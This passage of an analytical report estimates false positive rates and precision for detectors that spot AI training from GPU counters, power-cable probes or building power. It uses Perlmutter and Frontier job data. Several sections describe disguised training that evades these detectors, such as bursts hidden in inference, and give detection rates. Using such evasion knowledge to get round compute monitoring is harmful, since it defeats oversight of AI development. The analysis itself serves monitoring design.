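| Mixed cloud | 1% to 30%; working value 5% | 20% to 50%; working value 30% | Assumed, with some guidance from market research |
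| Data centre built for AI | 0% to 1%; working value 0% | 10% to 90%; working value 40% | Assumed, with some guidance from OpenAI's reported split |

The rest of the time goes mainly to AI use other than training. In the cloud and the AI data centre, most of it is probably inference.

The ranges for the science machine cover the estimates for Frontier, Aurora and JUPITER, and the working values lie between the INCITE shares of Frontier and Aurora. Even for this machine, "measured" means based only on awarded time and project descriptions.

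Training's share of the mixed cloud is the least well-supported number in the table. Joseph and colleagues found in 2024 that training used more processor hours than other AI work at the sites they surveyed. If AI uses about half of the cloud's time and training uses more than half of that, training's share is at least 25%. But those sites may not resemble the cloud's other customers, and inference has grown quickly since then.

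Converting these shares into numbers of jobs requires a further assumption about job size. If the average training job on the science machine uses twice as much accelerator time as the average of other jobs, training that takes 10% of the time makes up only about 5% of the jobs. In the AI data centre, "job" may not be a useful unit, since an inference service can run for months.

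## How often training detectors flag work that is not training

Rahman and Tajdari's false positive rate of 3.06% is an average over all the kinds of non-training work they tested. The rate for scientific programs alone could be anywhere from 0% to about 25% and still fit that average. Neither of the two studies that tested detectors on real chips names a production simulation code such as VASP.

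### A detector that reads the chip's own counters

Rahman and Tajdari took nine readings from Nvidia GPUs every second: how busy the chip was, how busy its memory was, how much memory was in use, the power draw, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the computer. They cut each recording into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each window. Some of these describe levels, such as average power, and others describe patterns over time, such as how closely the power draw at one moment resembles the draw ten seconds later.

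The detector is a random forest of 400 decision trees whose combined output gives the label. Rahman and Tajdari divided the runs into five groups and tested each group with a forest that had learned only from the other four. The forests labelled 98.21% of 26,496 windows correctly.

The version they would deploy works in two steps. The first forest classifies the work as AI or not, relying heavily on levels such as peak memory use and power draw. If so, a second forest classifies it as training or inference from the rhythm alone. The second forest was trained only on AI work, so a simulation that wrongly reaches it will be labelled either training or inference.

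A simulation that fills the GPU's memory and draws a lot of power might well get that far. Simulations also repeat the same calculation at each time step, which could resemble the repeated steps of training. If this guess about how mistakes would arise is right, large, regular simulations are more likely to be wrongly flagged than small or irregular ones.

### Why one paper reports both 100% accuracy and a 3% false positive rate

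Rahman and Tajdari also report 100% accuracy on new runs of undisguised work. The two results come from different tests:

| What the detector had to label | Result |
|---|---|
| New runs from the whole collection, including disguised training | 98.21% accuracy, 3.06% false positive rate |
| New runs of undisguised work, after learning from all nine GPU models | 100% accuracy |
| Runs on a GPU model that it had not learned from | 99.8% to 100% accuracy |
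| Undisguised programs that it had not learned from | 97.6% accuracy on average |

The collection includes 421 runs in which Rahman and Tajdari disguised training as something else. These runs may explain most of the missed training, but they can't explain the whole gap between 98.21% and 100%, because they are all training and so can't be false positives. The false positives in the 3.06% all came from ordinary, undisguised work, where the other test found no mistakes.

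The most likely explanation is that the detectors were trained on different data. Some of the disguised runs imitate inference or Fourier transforms, so a detector trained to catch them may be more likely to flag real inference and Fourier transforms. If so, a facility that isn't worried about disguised training could use a detector with a lower false positive rate. The two tests may also have differed in whether they counted errors by window or by run, since a detector can get a few windows of a run wrong and still label the run correctly.

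The 97.6% result is the most relevant to a supercomputer, where a detector would constantly have to classify programs that weren't in its training data. In the other tests, the detector could be trained on some runs of a program and tested on others. The 97.6% is an accuracy, so the errors could be missed training, wrong flags or both. If all of them were wrong flags on non-AI programs, and every program counted equally, the detector would mislabel an unfamiliar non-AI program about 12% to 14% of the time.

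### What the 3.06% covers

The 537 runs without training break down as follows:

| Type of work | Runs |
|---|---|
| Language model inference | 264 |
| Other inference, such as image classification and speech recognition | 88 |
| Scientific computing | 65 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 36 |
| Rendering and video processing | 36 |
| Idle GPUs | 34 |
| Other non-AI work | 14 |

If all runs had the same number of windows, a 3.06% false positive rate would be equivalent to the detector flagging every window of about 16 of the 537 runs as training. The false positive rate for scientific computing would be 25% if all 16 were scientific runs and 0% if all 16 were inference runs. In the second case, the rate for inference would be 4.7%.

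Inference probably caused most of the mistakes. In a separate experiment on one type of GPU, Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 inference settings and measured how much arithmetic each did per byte moved from memory. For about 35% of them, this ratio was in the same range as for training. They concluded that the ratio isn't enough to identify training, which is why their detector also uses rhythm. They also added more examples of language model inference in the last development round, presumably because the detector was mistakenly flagging it as training. So the rate of wrong flags among the 65 scientific runs is probably below 3%.

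That is mildly encouraging, but the scientific runs were of programs such as Fourier transforms and n-body simulations, which compute the motion of many bodies that attract one another. A Fourier transform is one step in many production codes. A real simulation combines several such steps, exchanges data between GPUs, and pauses periodically to save its results. Rahman and Tajdari list as weaknesses their limited range of programs and the lack of any run on more than eight GPUs or more than one node.

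The one-node limit matters less on Perlmutter, where most of the longer GPU jobs fit on a single node, than on Frontier, where large simulations run across thousands of nodes. Rahman and Tajdari trained their detector to recognise the traffic between GPUs that are training a large model together. Simulations also alternate between computing and exchanging data, and nobody has shown that the detector can distinguish their traffic from training traffic.

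The inference runs in the test also differ from the AI on science machines, because they were language models, image classifiers and similar programs rather than simulations with learned force models. Projects that use AI without mainly training it received more than a quarter of Aurora's 2026 INCITE time, so a high error rate on this kind of work would matter a lot there.

### A probe on the power cable

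Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 GPU and recorded the current 10 million times per second, for five seconds at a time. A regulator could own the probe, so nobody would have to trust the chip's own counters. Of the 930 recordings of undisguised work, 510 were training, 170 were inference and 250 were non-AI work. Their detector also uses two random forests, one to recognise AI and one to recognise training. It correctly classified 97% of the recordings as training, inference or non-AI work.

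This accuracy gives only a range for the false positive rate on non-AI work. The unrounded figure is 96.6%, which means about 32 mistakes. The rate would be 13% if every mistake was a non-AI recording labelled as training, and zero if the detector only confused training with inference.

The true figure is probably well below 13%. Gargiulo and Kulp also report a macro-averaged F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate for each class and gives the three classes equal weight. If all 32 mistakes had been non-AI work labelled as training, this score would be about 0.967. They report 0.955, which is close to what it would be if all the mistakes had been inference labelled as training. Other combinations could give the same score, so this is only weak evidence that inference was the main source of error here too.

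The 250 non-AI recordings cover 25 workloads, with ten recordings of each. One workload is an idle GPU, and each of the others repeats a single operation, such as sorting, copying memory, generating random numbers, computing Fourier transforms, or multiplying a sparse matrix (one that is mostly zeros) by a vector.

Several of these operations are also components of neural networks, including convolution, softmax, layer normalisation, and 8-bit and 16-bit matrix multiplication. This makes the test harder because the detector has to distinguish the parts of an AI program from the whole. However, an operation that repeats without interruption has a much steadier power draw than a program that moves between several kinds of work, which makes the two easier to tell apart. It's hard to say which effect is larger for simulations, particularly because they often use 64-bit arithmetic.

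### What a test with no mistakes would prove

Suppose that a detector makes no mistakes on the scientific runs, as Rahman and Tajdari's 100% result would imply if it covered all 65 of them. The true false positive rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p and the test contains n independent runs, the chance of seeing no mistakes is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p for which this chance is only 5%:

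(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n when n is large.

For 65 runs, 3/n is 4.6%. So even if a detector classified all 65 scientific runs correctly, its true false positive rate on scientific work could still be higher than the 3.06% for the whole collection.

Even 4.6% is too optimistic, because the runs aren't independent. If a detector correctly labels a Fourier transform once, it will probably do so again when the same program runs on the same GPU. Repeating a program shows that the result is stable, but it provides little information about other programs. A more cautious calculation counts each distinct program once:

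| What counts as one trial | Trials | 95% upper limit if there were no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari's scientific runs | 65 | 4.6% |
| All their non-AI runs | 185 | 1.6% |
| Their distinct non-AI programs | 16 | 17% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp's non-AI recordings | 250 | 1.2% |
| Their distinct non-AI workloads | 25 | 11% |

The limits for 16 and 25 trials use the exact formula because 3/n is too high for small samples. Rahman and Tajdari's paper is inconsistent about the number of non-AI programs. The number is 16 in a table and 19 in the text, but subtracting the AI programs from the stated total of 162 would leave 29. The limit would be about 15% for 19 programs and 10% for 29.

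Most of those programs may not be scientific, since they also include mining, rendering and idle GPUs. If only five were scientific, and the detector flagged none of them, the upper limit on its false-positive rate for scientific programs would still be 45%. The formula also assumes that the programs are a random sample of those that run on Frontier, which they clearly aren't, since nobody picked them from its job log.

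A test would have to run about 300 programs without a wrong flag to show that fewer than 1% of programs cause one. A facility could learn a lot from a much smaller test by starting with its most common programs. A careful test of VASP alone would give the error rate for about a fifth of the GPU jobs on Perlmutter.

### Detecting training from a building's power draw

A third detector has a false positive rate that its designers chose in advance. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) aims to recognise training from a single meter on a data centre's power supply. When many GPUs train a model together, they alternate between computing and exchanging results, which takes less power. This cycle repeats about once per second, so the building's power draw rises and falls at a steady frequency.

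Their detector splits a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures the strength of each frequency from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second in each piece. It then looks for a frequency that stays strong throughout the recording. The frequency can drift slowly, because a real training run speeds up and slows down. If the signal is strong enough on average, the detector reports training.

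Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of recordings without a large training run would exceed it. At that threshold, the detector found 96% to 100% of large training runs, depending on how much the frequency drifted. All the recordings came from a mathematical model of a data centre, and in those without a large training run, the main work was inference. The 1% is therefore a rate they chose, and it applies only to inference as they modelled it.

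They point out that the detector responds to any work with a rhythm similar to that of training. A large simulation that computes for most of a second and then exchanges data could have exactly this rhythm, while one with a time step of a few milliseconds would be far outside the detector's range. The false positive rate could be close to 100% for some simulations and close to zero for others. The same code could even move in or out of the range, since the length of its time step depends on the problem size and the number of nodes.

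A facility could instead set the threshold using recordings of its own work. Kimpson and colleagues suggest using ones known to contain no training, which a national laboratory could easily make while running simulations. But if many simulations have the same rhythm as training, the threshold would have to be high to keep the false positive rate at 1%, and the detector would miss more training.

### Measurements of real scientific programs

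The best evidence on production codes comes from *Minos*, a study of power management by Jain, Jiang and colleagues (2026). They measured the power draw of several well-known simulation codes and AI programs on AMD GPUs every one or two milliseconds. They grouped the programs by the share of time each spent at different power levels, to predict how a new program would respond to a limit on the chip's clock speed.

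The groups mixed simulation and AI programs. The high-power group included LAMMPS (molecular dynamics), LULESH (shock waves in fluids) and LSMS (electrons in metals), along with image generation, language model inference and a training run of ResNet50, an image classifier. LAMMPS and ResNet50 were, however, the two least similar programs in that group. In another comparison, the closest match for a language model running inference was MILC, which simulates quarks.

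These groupings show that a training detector using only power levels would work poorly on a scientific supercomputer. The groupings don't give a false positive rate, because Jain and colleagues ignored the order of the readings, and training detectors rely on the repeating pattern in that order.

Their measurements also show why a few test runs per code wouldn't be enough. MILC on a small grid drew little power and spent most of its time waiting for memory, but on a larger grid it fell into different groups for both power and chip use. A detector that correctly classifies a small test case might therefore misclassify the full-size simulation. LSMS leaves the GPU nearly idle most of the time, with short bursts of intense work. Each cycle lasts tens of seconds, so a five-second recording could catch only the burst or only the idle period.

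### Earlier classifiers

Researchers have identified programs from their power use and activity for years. *Catch Me If You Can* (2020) describes a method that uses one power sensor to recognise the programs running on a whole rack of supercomputer nodes. *Machine Learning Algorithms for Active Monitoring of High Performance Computing* (2020) reports more than 90% accuracy in identifying three real applications in a cloud, including OpenFOAM, which simulates fluid flow. This is good evidence that real scientific programs leave recognisable traces. But recognising a program from a known list is easier than deciding whether an unfamiliar one is training, and neither result is a false positive rate for a training detector.

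Rahman and Tajdari cite two other papers as evidence that classifiers can tell machine learning from other computing, but neither paper tests this. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used 3,430 labelled jobs, all of which trained neural networks. The classifier had to identify which of 26 types of network was running, and the best version was right about 93% of the time. The jobs included no simulations, so the results don't show how often a classifier would mistake a simulation for training.

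The other paper, which Rahman and Tajdari list under a different title, is *Monitoring and characterizing GPU Usage* by Weakley, Michael and colleagues, a report on GPU use at Indiana University. A panel of experts labelled 645 programs as AI or not AI, using the programs' names and project descriptions. The study did not involve a detector, but the panel labelled 47% of the programs, about 300, as non-AI, which is the number needed to show a false-positive rate below 1%.

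Those programs would make an excellent test set if someone ran them again. The existing records aren't suitable because they contain one summary for each process rather than a reading every second. They do show that 53% of the 295,470 jobs that requested GPUs never used them. A detector should rarely mistake an idle GPU for training, so the false positive rate over all jobs could be much lower than the rate over jobs that keep the GPU busy.

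### AMD and Intel accelerators

Both studies on real chips used only Nvidia hardware, whereas Frontier has AMD accelerators and Aurora has Intel ones. The tested hardware is closer to that of Perlmutter and JUPITER. Rahman and Tajdari tested both memory sizes of the A100 that Perlmutter uses, as well as the H100 and H200, which are from the same generation as JUPITER's chips.

The detector was at least 99.8% accurate on each unfamiliar Nvidia model after learning from the other eight. Learning from a single model worked much less well. Detectors that had learned from one consumer GPU often got fewer than half of the labels right on data centre GPUs, which is worse than tossing a coin. So a detector seems to need examples from a variety of similar chips, and this one had no examples from AMD or Intel chips.

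AMD GPUs provide readings similar to Nvidia's, but they don't mean quite the same thing. Jain and colleagues avoided comparing how busy AMD and Nvidia GPUs were because the two companies measure it differently. They also found that AMD's standard power reading averages out rapid changes, so they calculated power from an energy counter instead and then had to smooth the result. A detector that relies on the rhythm of Nvidia's power readings could therefore do badly on Frontier's AMD GPUs even if both companies' chips drew power in the same way. An external probe like Gargiulo and Kulp's avoids differences in software, but the chips may still have different power patterns.

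Oak Ridge could collect suitable examples, since Karimi and colleagues have already analysed three months of GPU power readings from Frontier. Someone would first have to label the jobs. At NERSC, Oztop and colleagues have already identified the VASP jobs by program name. But NERSC's readings are ten seconds apart, so a 30-second window contains about three, compared with 30 in Rahman and Tajdari's test. To measure the false positive rate on VASP, NERSC would need to take readings more often for a sample of jobs, or build a detector that works with far fewer readings.

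## Calculating the expected number of wrongly flagged jobs

At the false positive rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured, a training detector would have wrongly flagged about 67 research jobs a day on Perlmutter in March 2025. That estimate is the product of three numbers, and only the number of jobs is well measured. A second formula gives the detector's precision, which depends heavily on the training share.

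### The two formulas

Suppose that a machine runs N jobs and that a fraction s of them are scientific computing without AI. If the detector wrongly flags a fraction f of this kind of work, the expected number of wrongly flagged research jobs is

N × s × f.

Expected values add up even when the mistakes are related, so the formula still holds if the detector tends to flag every run of the same program. But the count in a particular month could then be far from the average.

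For precision, let p be the training share, d the detection rate and g the false positive rate on all non-training work. The detector correctly flags N × p × d jobs and wrongly flags N × (1 − p) × g. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags removes N:

precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)g).

*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the same formula for rare events in general. *Intrusion Detection* (Beznosov, 2012) reproduces Axelsson's example of a computer system that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from break-ins. A detector that catches all 20 and wrongly flags one in every 100,000 innocent records has a precision of about 66%. If it catches only 70% of the break-in records, precision falls only to 58%.

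It's often easier to work with the ratio of right flags to wrong ones:

right flags / wrong flags = p/(1 − p) × d/g.

With Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, d/g is about 32, so a flag multiplies the odds that a job is training by 32. Right and wrong flags are equally common when the training share is 3%, and below that most flags are wrong. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives a similar criterion for mass surveillance: flags become unreliable once the expected number of innocent people flagged is comparable to the number of real targets caught.

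### Why science needs its own error rate

The first formula uses f, the false positive rate on science, and the second uses g, the rate on everything that isn't training. If a fraction a of the jobs are other non-training work, mostly inference, and the detector wrongly flags a fraction h of them, then

g = (s × f + a × h) / (s + a).

Consider 10,000 jobs, of which 7,000 are science without AI, 2,000 are inference and 1,000 are training. If f and h are both 3.06%, the detector wrongly flags 214 science jobs and 61 inference jobs, and its precision is 78%. If f is 0.5% and h is 10%, it wrongly flags 35 science jobs and 200 inference jobs, and its precision is 81%. A regulator would see little difference in precision between the two cases, but scientists whose jobs don't use AI would get about a sixth as many inquiries in the second.

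There is some direct evidence that the two rates differ. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) fitted a detector of Gargiulo and Kulp's design to new recordings from one GPU, then ran it continuously on the same GPU. The detector raised three false alarms in about half an hour of language model inference, and none in nearly an hour of non-AI work or in more than eight hours of idling. The rate was 6.3 false alarms per hour for inference alone and 0.3 per hour across all three, but that average depends mostly on how long Kimpson left the GPU idle.

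Three alarms are a very small sample. The non-AI recording was twice as long as the inference recording, so if false alarms were equally likely at any moment of either, the chance of all three falling in the inference recording would be (1/3)^3, or about 4%. The non-AI work also consisted of matrix multiplication, memory-heavy operations and programs with a deliberately regular rhythm, so we can infer little from these results about how often the detector would flag a climate model.

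For some detectors, f could be close to 100%. Kimpson also tested a detector that learns only the work an operator has declared and flags anything else. It flagged 99.8% of the non-AI recording, which was correct because that work was undeclared. On a supercomputer, such a detector would probably flag every simulation code that nobody had recorded for it in advance. Even one recording per code might not be enough, because a detector fitted to a few minutes of inference from one day flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days.

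### The training share hidden in a published precision

Rearranging the ratio of right flags to wrong ones gives the training share in a published test. Rahman and Tajdari report a precision of 97.39%, a detection rate of 98.90% and a false positive rate of 3.06%, so

p/(1 − p) = (0.9739/0.0261) × (0.0306/0.9890) ≈ 1.15,

which makes p about 54%. More than half of the windows in the test were therefore training.

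The detector's accuracy of 98.21% implies that training made up about 65% of the runs, but the actual share was 62%. The detector was almost equally accurate on training and on other work, so a change of 0.2 percentage points in its overall accuracy moves the implied share by about 10 points. Averaging the results over several rounds of testing might be enough to explain the difference.

The next table keeps Rahman and Tajdari's two error rates and changes only the training share.

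| Training share | Right flags per 1,000 jobs | Wrong flags per 1,000 jobs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 530 | 14 | 97% |
| 30% | 297 | 21 | 93% |
| 10% | 99 | 28 | 78% |
| 2% | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 31 | 3% |

Precision falls mainly because there are fewer right flags, since wrong flags can't exceed 31 per 1,000 jobs.

### One month on Perlmutter

Perlmutter is the best case for a worked estimate because Cankur and colleagues counted its GPU jobs for a whole month. The calculation makes three assumptions:

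- The detector monitors only the 75,703 jobs that they analysed.
- 90% of those jobs are science without AI. Between 9% and 15% looked like neural networks, so this is near the top of the plausible range.
- The detector makes one decision per job and wrongly flags 3.06% of the science jobs, although that rate comes from 30-second windows of mostly inference.

The expected number of wrongly flagged research jobs is then 75,703 × 0.90 × 0.0306, or about 2,085 in 31 days. If a staff member needed half an hour to resolve each flag, the wrong flags alone would occupy about six people full-time.

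Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Wrongly flagged research jobs per day |
|---|---|
| As above | 67 |
| Only the 64% of jobs that used double precision are science without AI | 48 |
| The detector also monitors short and idle jobs, for at least 160,000 in total | at least 142 |
| f is 0.5% | 11 |
| f is 4.6%, the limit after 65 independent runs without a mistake | 101 |
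| f is 25%, the most that fits Rahman and Tajdari's average | 549 |

The estimate in the row for short and idle jobs is probably too high, because a detector should rarely mistake an idle GPU for training. The false positive rate affects the result far more than the other two inputs, because its highest plausible value is at least 50 times its lowest.

A facility might want fewer than one wrongly flagged research job per week. Perlmutter ran about 15,400 science jobs a week under these assumptions, so f would have to be below 1/15,400, or about 0.0065%, which is around 470 times lower than 3.06%. Showing that a detector is this good would take about 46,000 independent science runs without any wrong flags, by the 3/n rule for tests without mistakes.

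Calculating the detector's precision for the same month also requires an assumption about the share of jobs that were training. Suppose 5% were training and 5% were other AI use. The detector would correctly flag about 3,740 jobs and wrongly flag 2,200, including those in the other AI category, so its precision would be 63%. Staff couldn't safely ignore its flags, but more than a third would be for permitted work.

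### Turning node-hour shares into job shares

Award records give shares of node-hours rather than jobs, so using them directly in the formulas can produce large errors. On a machine with 10 training jobs of 1,000 node-hours each and 990 simulations of 10 node-hours each, training is about 50% of the node-hours but 1% of the jobs. The detector would correctly flag about 10 jobs and wrongly flag about 30, for a precision of 25%. Using 50% as the training share would give an expected precision of 97%.

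The conversion needs r, the average size of a training job divided by the average size of the other jobs, both in node-hours. If training takes a fraction t of the node-hours, then

training share of jobs = (t/r) / (t/r + 1 − t).

Measured job sizes vary widely. In ten months of data from the Dutch cluster Lisa, Chu and colleagues found that machine learning jobs ran for 2.71 hours on average and other jobs for 0.83 hours. Nearly all of the jobs used a single node, so r would be about 3 if training jobs resembled machine learning jobs as a whole.

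The ratio is much larger where companies build language models. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a commercial Japanese cluster with 800 GPUs, used by a single language model project. Jobs on 17 or more nodes were 3.3% of all jobs and took 73.3% of the GPU time, while single-node jobs were 76.9% of all jobs and took 1.8%. The average job on 17 or more nodes therefore used about 80 times as much GPU time as the average smaller job. Most of the work in these large jobs was further training of existing models, but some training jobs used fewer nodes, so 80 is only a rough guide to r.

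*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) separates the jobs by purpose. Pretraining, the long first stage of building a language model, made up 0.9% of the jobs on one cluster but used 69.5% of the GPU time. On another cluster, it made up 3.2% of the jobs and used 94.0% of the GPU time. The average pretraining job used about 250 times as much GPU time as the average other job on the first cluster, and about 470 times as much on the second.

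Training jobs can also be smaller than average. In Zou and colleagues' work on atomic forces, where fine-tuning took minutes and each quantum-mechanical calculation took over an hour, r was around 0.1.

The table shows the effect on a machine where training takes 10% of the node-hours.

| Size of a training job relative to other jobs | Training share of jobs | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 97% |
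| 1 | 10% | 78% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 54% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 26% |
| 80 | 0.14% | 4% |

So the same figure from an award tally could mean that nearly all of a detector's flags are right or that nearly all are wrong. A ratio in the hundreds is unlikely on Frontier, because its time limits split a long training run into many jobs. But Frontier's real ratio is unknown, which makes any estimate of precision there much more uncertain. The expected number of wrong flags depends less on the ratio, because it can't exceed N × f, and on a machine used mostly for simulation, most jobs will usually be simulations too.

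### Counting wrongly flagged node-hours

Award shares work directly if the result is also in node-hours. Let H be the total node-hours, S the share that goes to science without AI, and F the fraction of those science node-hours that belong to wrongly flagged jobs. Then

wrongly flagged science node-hours = H × S × F.

F equals f only if the detector is equally likely to flag small and large jobs. If it mostly flags large simulations, F is higher than f.

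On the machine with 10 training jobs, wrongly flagged simulations use about 300 node-hours and correctly flagged training uses about 9,900. Precision is therefore 97% by node-hours, compared with 25% by jobs. The number of jobs is the better measure if every flag leads to a conversation with a research group, but if a flag pauses the job, node-hours are better because they measure how much science stops. Frontier can supply about 227,000 node-hours a day. If 70% of them go to science without AI and F is 3.06%, wrongly flagged simulations would use about 4,900 node-hours a day, or about 2% of the machine's capacity.

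A count of alarms can mislead without a measure of how long they last. In Kimpson's test, the training detector started 6.3 alarms an hour on inference but was in alarm only 1% of the time. The detector that flags anything undeclared was in alarm 99.8% of the time on non-AI work, although it started only 4.2 alarms an hour. It started fewer mainly because each alarm lasted so long.

### Results for the three kinds of machine

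The next table applies Rahman and Tajdari's error rates to 10,000 jobs on a science machine, in a mixed cloud and in a data centre built for AI. It uses the working values for each population, with results for the ends of the ranges in brackets. It assumes all jobs are the same size, so shares of accelerator time equal shares of jobs.

| Population | Wrongly flagged science jobs | All wrong flags | Right flags | Precision |
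|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science machine | 214 (107 to 260) | 275 | 989 | 78% (63% to 95%) |
| Mixed cloud | 15 (3 to 92) | 214 | 2,967 | 93% (89% to 97%) |
| Data centre built for AI | 0 (0 to 3) | 184 | 3,956 | 96% (78% to almost 100%) |

The total number of wrong flags is similar in all three populations, but scientists have to answer most of them on the science machine, while customers running inference have to answer most of them in the cloud. If training jobs on the science machine were three times as large as other jobs, the detector's precision there would fall from 78% to 54%, but the number of wrongly flagged science jobs would rise only from 214 to about 230.

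A cloud could still produce more wrong flags on simulations than a national laboratory because it is bigger. A provider with a million accelerators that used 5% of their time for simulation would have the equivalent of 50,000 accelerators running simulations. Frontier has about 38,000 accelerators, so with 70% of their time used for simulation, it would have the equivalent of fewer than 27,000. With the same job sizes and error rates, the cloud would wrongly flag nearly twice as many simulations as Frontier.

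The figures for the AI data centre depend almost entirely on the error rate for inference. Improving f would barely change them, and a detector tested only on simulations could be useless there.

### Raising the threshold

A higher threshold reduces the number of wrong flags, but the probability that work with a given score is training depends on how much of the machine's work is training. Rahman and Tajdari gave training and other work equal total weight when they fitted their detector, so its score should be closest to a true probability on a machine where half of the work is training. On that machine, a score of 90% means the odds are 9 to 1 that the work is training. The same score means even odds on a machine with 10% training, and a probability of about 16% on one with 2%. To flag only work that is more likely than not to be training, the operator would need a threshold of 90% on the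 machine with 10% training and 98% on the one with 2%.

A simple model gives a rough estimate of how much training a stricter threshold would miss. In the model, the scores of training jobs follow a bell curve on a suitable scale, and the scores of other jobs follow another of equal width. Given the measured detection and false positive rates, the centres of the curves are about 4.2 standard deviations apart, and this distance determines the detection rate at every other threshold. The table applies the model to the Perlmutter month, with 90% of the jobs counted as science without AI and 5% as training.

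| False positive rate | Detection rate | Wrongly flagged science jobs | Missed training jobs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.06% | 98.9% | 2,085 | 42 | 63% |
| 1% | 96.7% | 681 | 126 | 84% |
| 0.1% | 86% | 68 | 537 | 98% |
| 0.0065% | 63% | 4 | 1,394 | Almost 100% |

Lowering the rate of wrong flags from 3.06% to 1% seems worthwhile, since it would wrongly flag about 1,400 fewer science jobs and miss 84 more training jobs. Reducing wrong flags to one a week would mean missing more than a third of the training jobs. The model could easily be too optimistic, because a few simulations may resemble training so closely that no reasonable threshold separates them.

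Raising the threshold would probably reduce detection of disguised training the most, since its scores are closer to those of permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari's detector already caught only 43% of the hardest disguise they tried, which hides short bursts of training in a stream of inference and changes only a small part of the model.

Catching more of this training tends to raise the number of false alarms. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that looks for the brief dip in power when a model updates its parameters. The rule raised detection of a similar disguise from between 48% and 88% to at least 98%. On recordings they hadn't used to set the rule, it also raised the false alarm rate by 0.6 percentage points for one version of the detector and 2.5 for another. An extra 0.6 points would wrongly flag about 400 more of Perlmutter's science jobs in the month.

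Kimpson found a starker version of this trade-off when applying two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published detectors to new recordings. One, built using examples of disguised training, caught all three runs that hid training alongside inference, but it also flagged every window in which a language model was only reading prompts. The other, built without such examples, flagged 2.4% of the prompt-reading windows but completely missed one of the hidden runs.

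A better algorithm may not help much if it uses the same readings. Kimpson and colleagues compared their detector for a whole building's power draw with the Neyman–Pearson optimum, the highest detection rate that any test could reach at a given false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 1%, their detector was already within 4 percentage points of that optimum. In that simulation, cutting false alarms much further would require recording for longer, taking another kind of measurement, or accepting more missed training.

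## How repeated readings, job size and clustered errors change the count

The estimate of 2,085 wrongly flagged research jobs a month on Perlmutter treats each job as one independent trial with a 3.06% chance of a mistake. A real detector makes hundreds of decisions about a typical job, and its mistakes probably cluster on particular programs. With a 3.06% error rate per decision, the detector could flag nearly every innocent job or almost none, depending on how the operator combines the decisions.

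### From windows to jobs

Rahman and Tajdari started a new 30-second window every 15 seconds. The average single-node job on Perlmutter lasted about 55 minutes, or 3,300 seconds, so it contains (3,300 − 30)/15 + 1 = 219 windows. If the job is an ordinary simulation, a detector with an error rate of 3.06% per window would wrongly label about seven of them as training.

The operator needs a rule for turning 219 labels into one decision. Suppose it flags a job if any window looks like training. If the errors are independent, the chance of flagging an innocent job is

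1 − (1 − 0.0306)^219 ≈ 99.9%.

Neighbouring windows share half their readings, so they aren't independent. But the job contains 110 windows that don't overlap, and these alone would give a 97% chance.

The operator could instead flag a job only if most of its windows look like training. If errors are independent, an innocent job would need 110 wrong windows to be flagged, when the expected number is seven, so this will essentially never happen. If the detector instead labels all of a job's windows correctly or all of them wrongly, both rules flag 3.06% of innocent jobs, as in the simple calculation.

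Vets face the same problem when they test every cow in a herd. *Towards Risk-Based Test Protocols* considers an average-sized British herd without tuberculosis. At the average of the published error rates, nine out of ten tests of such a herd would wrongly identify at least one cow as infected. False positives are more likely in larger herds, and would be more likely in longer jobs. If errors were independent, the any-window rule would flag 29% of innocent three-minute jobs and 70% of innocent ten-minute ones.

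The truth is probably between independence and complete dependence. Faes, Aerts and colleagues (2011), in *Estimating herd prevalence on the basis of aggregate testing of animals*, give a formula for this case. It lets each herd, or here each job, have its own rate of positive results, spread around the overall average. If g is the average false positive rate per window, n the number of windows and ρ the correlation between results in the same job, the chance of at least one wrong window is

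1 − ∏ [1 − g(1 − ρ)/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)],

where the product runs over k from 0 to n − 1. The table applies this model to a job with 219 windows.

| Correlation between windows | Innocent jobs flagged if any window is positive | Innocent jobs flagged if most windows are positive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 99.9% | almost 0% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.03% |
| 0.3 | 29% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 2.2% |
| 0.8 | 7% | 3.0% |
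| 1 (fully dependent) | 3.06% | 3.06% |

The any-window rule does badly unless the correlation is very high. The majority rule never does worse than 3.06% in this table, so the simple calculation looks like a reasonable upper estimate for an operator who uses that rule, provided that 3.06% is the right rate for science.

### How strongly errors within a job depend on each other

A simulation repeats much the same calculation for most of its run, so whatever makes one window look like training will probably recur in the next. Rahman and Tajdari seem to have expected this, since they never put windows from the same run in both the training data and the test data.

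Cankur and colleagues provide indirect evidence from Perlmutter. They labelled each reading by whether arithmetic or memory was limiting the job's speed. Arithmetic was the limit in 12% of all readings, but 19% of jobs had a majority of such readings. Almost no job would have had such a majority if each reading had an independent 12% chance of being limited by arithmetic. A training detector uses similar readings, though this label isn't its output.

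Complete dependence is unlikely, though. In the median job that used only double precision, average GPU utilisation was about 40% of its peak. A program that alternates between busy and quiet phases gives the detector several patterns to classify, and the detector could classify the main loop correctly but misclassify the phase that saves results.

Rahman and Tajdari could calculate the correlation from their existing recordings. The result might not apply to long jobs, because their runs averaged less than three minutes, too short to include many of the phases of an hour-long simulation.

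If the correlation is high, watching a job for longer won't help much. In the model used by Faes and colleagues, correlation multiplies the variance of the number of positive windows by 1 + ρ(n − 1). With ρ at 0.5 and 219 windows, that factor is 110, so they provide about as much information as two independent windows.

### Choosing how many windows are enough

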